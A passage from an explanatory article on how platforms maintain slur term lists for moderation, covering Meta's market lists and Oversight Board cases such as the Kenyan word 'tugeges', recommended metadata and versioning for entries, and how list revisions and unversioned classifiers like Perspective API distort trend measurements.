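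Platforms make these mistakes on real posts. Meta's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) covers five posts that the company removed and later restored, from Greece, Germany, Ecuador, the United States and India. In the Greek post, a drag queen described themselves with a word for gay men. The Indian post told the story of a 19th-century revolutionary and repeatedly used a caste name that people also use as a slur. Meta's rules already allowed such uses, but the company noticed its errors only after the Oversight Board, which reviews its moderation decisions, took up the cases.

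### Adding and retiring entries

Meta's procedure is one of the few that a large platform has described in detail. *How We Create and Use Market-Specific Slur Lists* (2022) explains that the company keeps a list for each "market", a combination of region and language. To propose a word, regional staff must collect at least 50 posts that contain it and study how people use it. Staff review every list once a year to decide whether each word is still offensive. When moderators can't tell from the context whether a use is acceptable, they lean towards treating it as a violation, whereas Liartis and colleagues told their model to do the opposite.

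A Kenyan case shows how long it can take to list a word that has turned derogatory. *Tugeges* comes from a Kikuyu word for staring in puzzlement. During the 2022 elections, people used it for Kikuyu voters who supposedly voted without thinking. Meta added it to its Swahili list in January 2024. By then, people were already beginning to use it for anyone with blind political loyalty, according to the Oversight Board's *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur*.

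In early 2025 Meta's software deleted a comment that applied the word to a politician's supporters, and a human moderator rejected the user's appeal. Meta took the word off the list in July 2025, after the Board asked about it, and restored the comment five months after the user wrote it. The word had been on the list for 18 months, so a yearly review should have reached it at least once. Meta told the Board that how often it reviews the list depends on its resources. Listing the word was not unreasonable, since Kenya's commission on social cohesion called it hurtful and dehumanising in June 2024, though it did not class it as hate speech.

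In April 2025 the Oversight Board recommended that Meta add to its list a long-established Polish word for Black people that some speakers now consider offensive and others defend. In its reply, *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants Bundle* (2024, last updated June 2025), Meta agreed to assess the word and to involve outside groups earlier in its yearly reviews. It also holds extra reviews around elections and during crises. Without an extra review or a special request, a word that became popular in late 2025, as "goyslop" did, could go unreviewed until the following summer.

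### Dated entries and old versions

Many of these errors come from storing a word with too little information. A list that people can revise needs more than spellings.

| What to record | Example | Error it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Each sense separately | "Snowflake" as ice, plant and insult | Flagging a weather report |
| When each sense was in use | "Karen" as a recent insult | Flagging a newspaper from 1950 |
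| Where people use it | "Nutter" as a British insult | Flagging an American surname |
| Acceptable uses | "Queer" as a name for oneself | Deleting a post about Pride |
| When and why an entry was retired | *Tugeges*, July 2025, broader meaning | Deleting political comments, or adding the word again by mistake |

Maintainers should give a retired entry an end date instead of deleting it, because a researcher studying Kenyan posts from 2022 still needs *tugeges*. Each revision of the list also needs a version number. Ali and colleagues counted 11,008 entries in HurtLex and 1,565 in Hatebase, while Franzese and colleagues counted 8,228 and 2,589. Without version numbers, readers can't tell whether the teams downloaded different editions or cleaned the same edition differently.

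Old versions of a term list matter most for measuring trends. Suppose a team checks 10,000 posts from 2024 with that year's list and 10,000 posts from 2026 with a revised list. If it has kept both lists, it can run each on both sets of posts.

| | Flagged in 2024 posts | Flagged in 2026 posts |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 list | 100 | 90 |
| 2026 list | 135 | 140 |

Comparing each year's posts using that year's list suggests a rise of 40%, from 100 to 140. Using the 2026 list for both years shows a rise of about 4%, and using the 2024 list for both shows a fall of 10%, so most of the apparent increase comes from the revision. The true trend is uncertain because the 2024 list misses newer insults and the 2026 list may lack some that people have stopped using, but the team can at least report the range.

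Researchers who relied on Perspective API, Google's widely used toxicity classifier, can't make this comparison. Hartmann (2026) documents that Google updated the model periodically without version numbers or announcements, so a change in scores between two dates may come from the model rather than the text. Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service. After that, nobody outside Google will be able to recalculate an old score.
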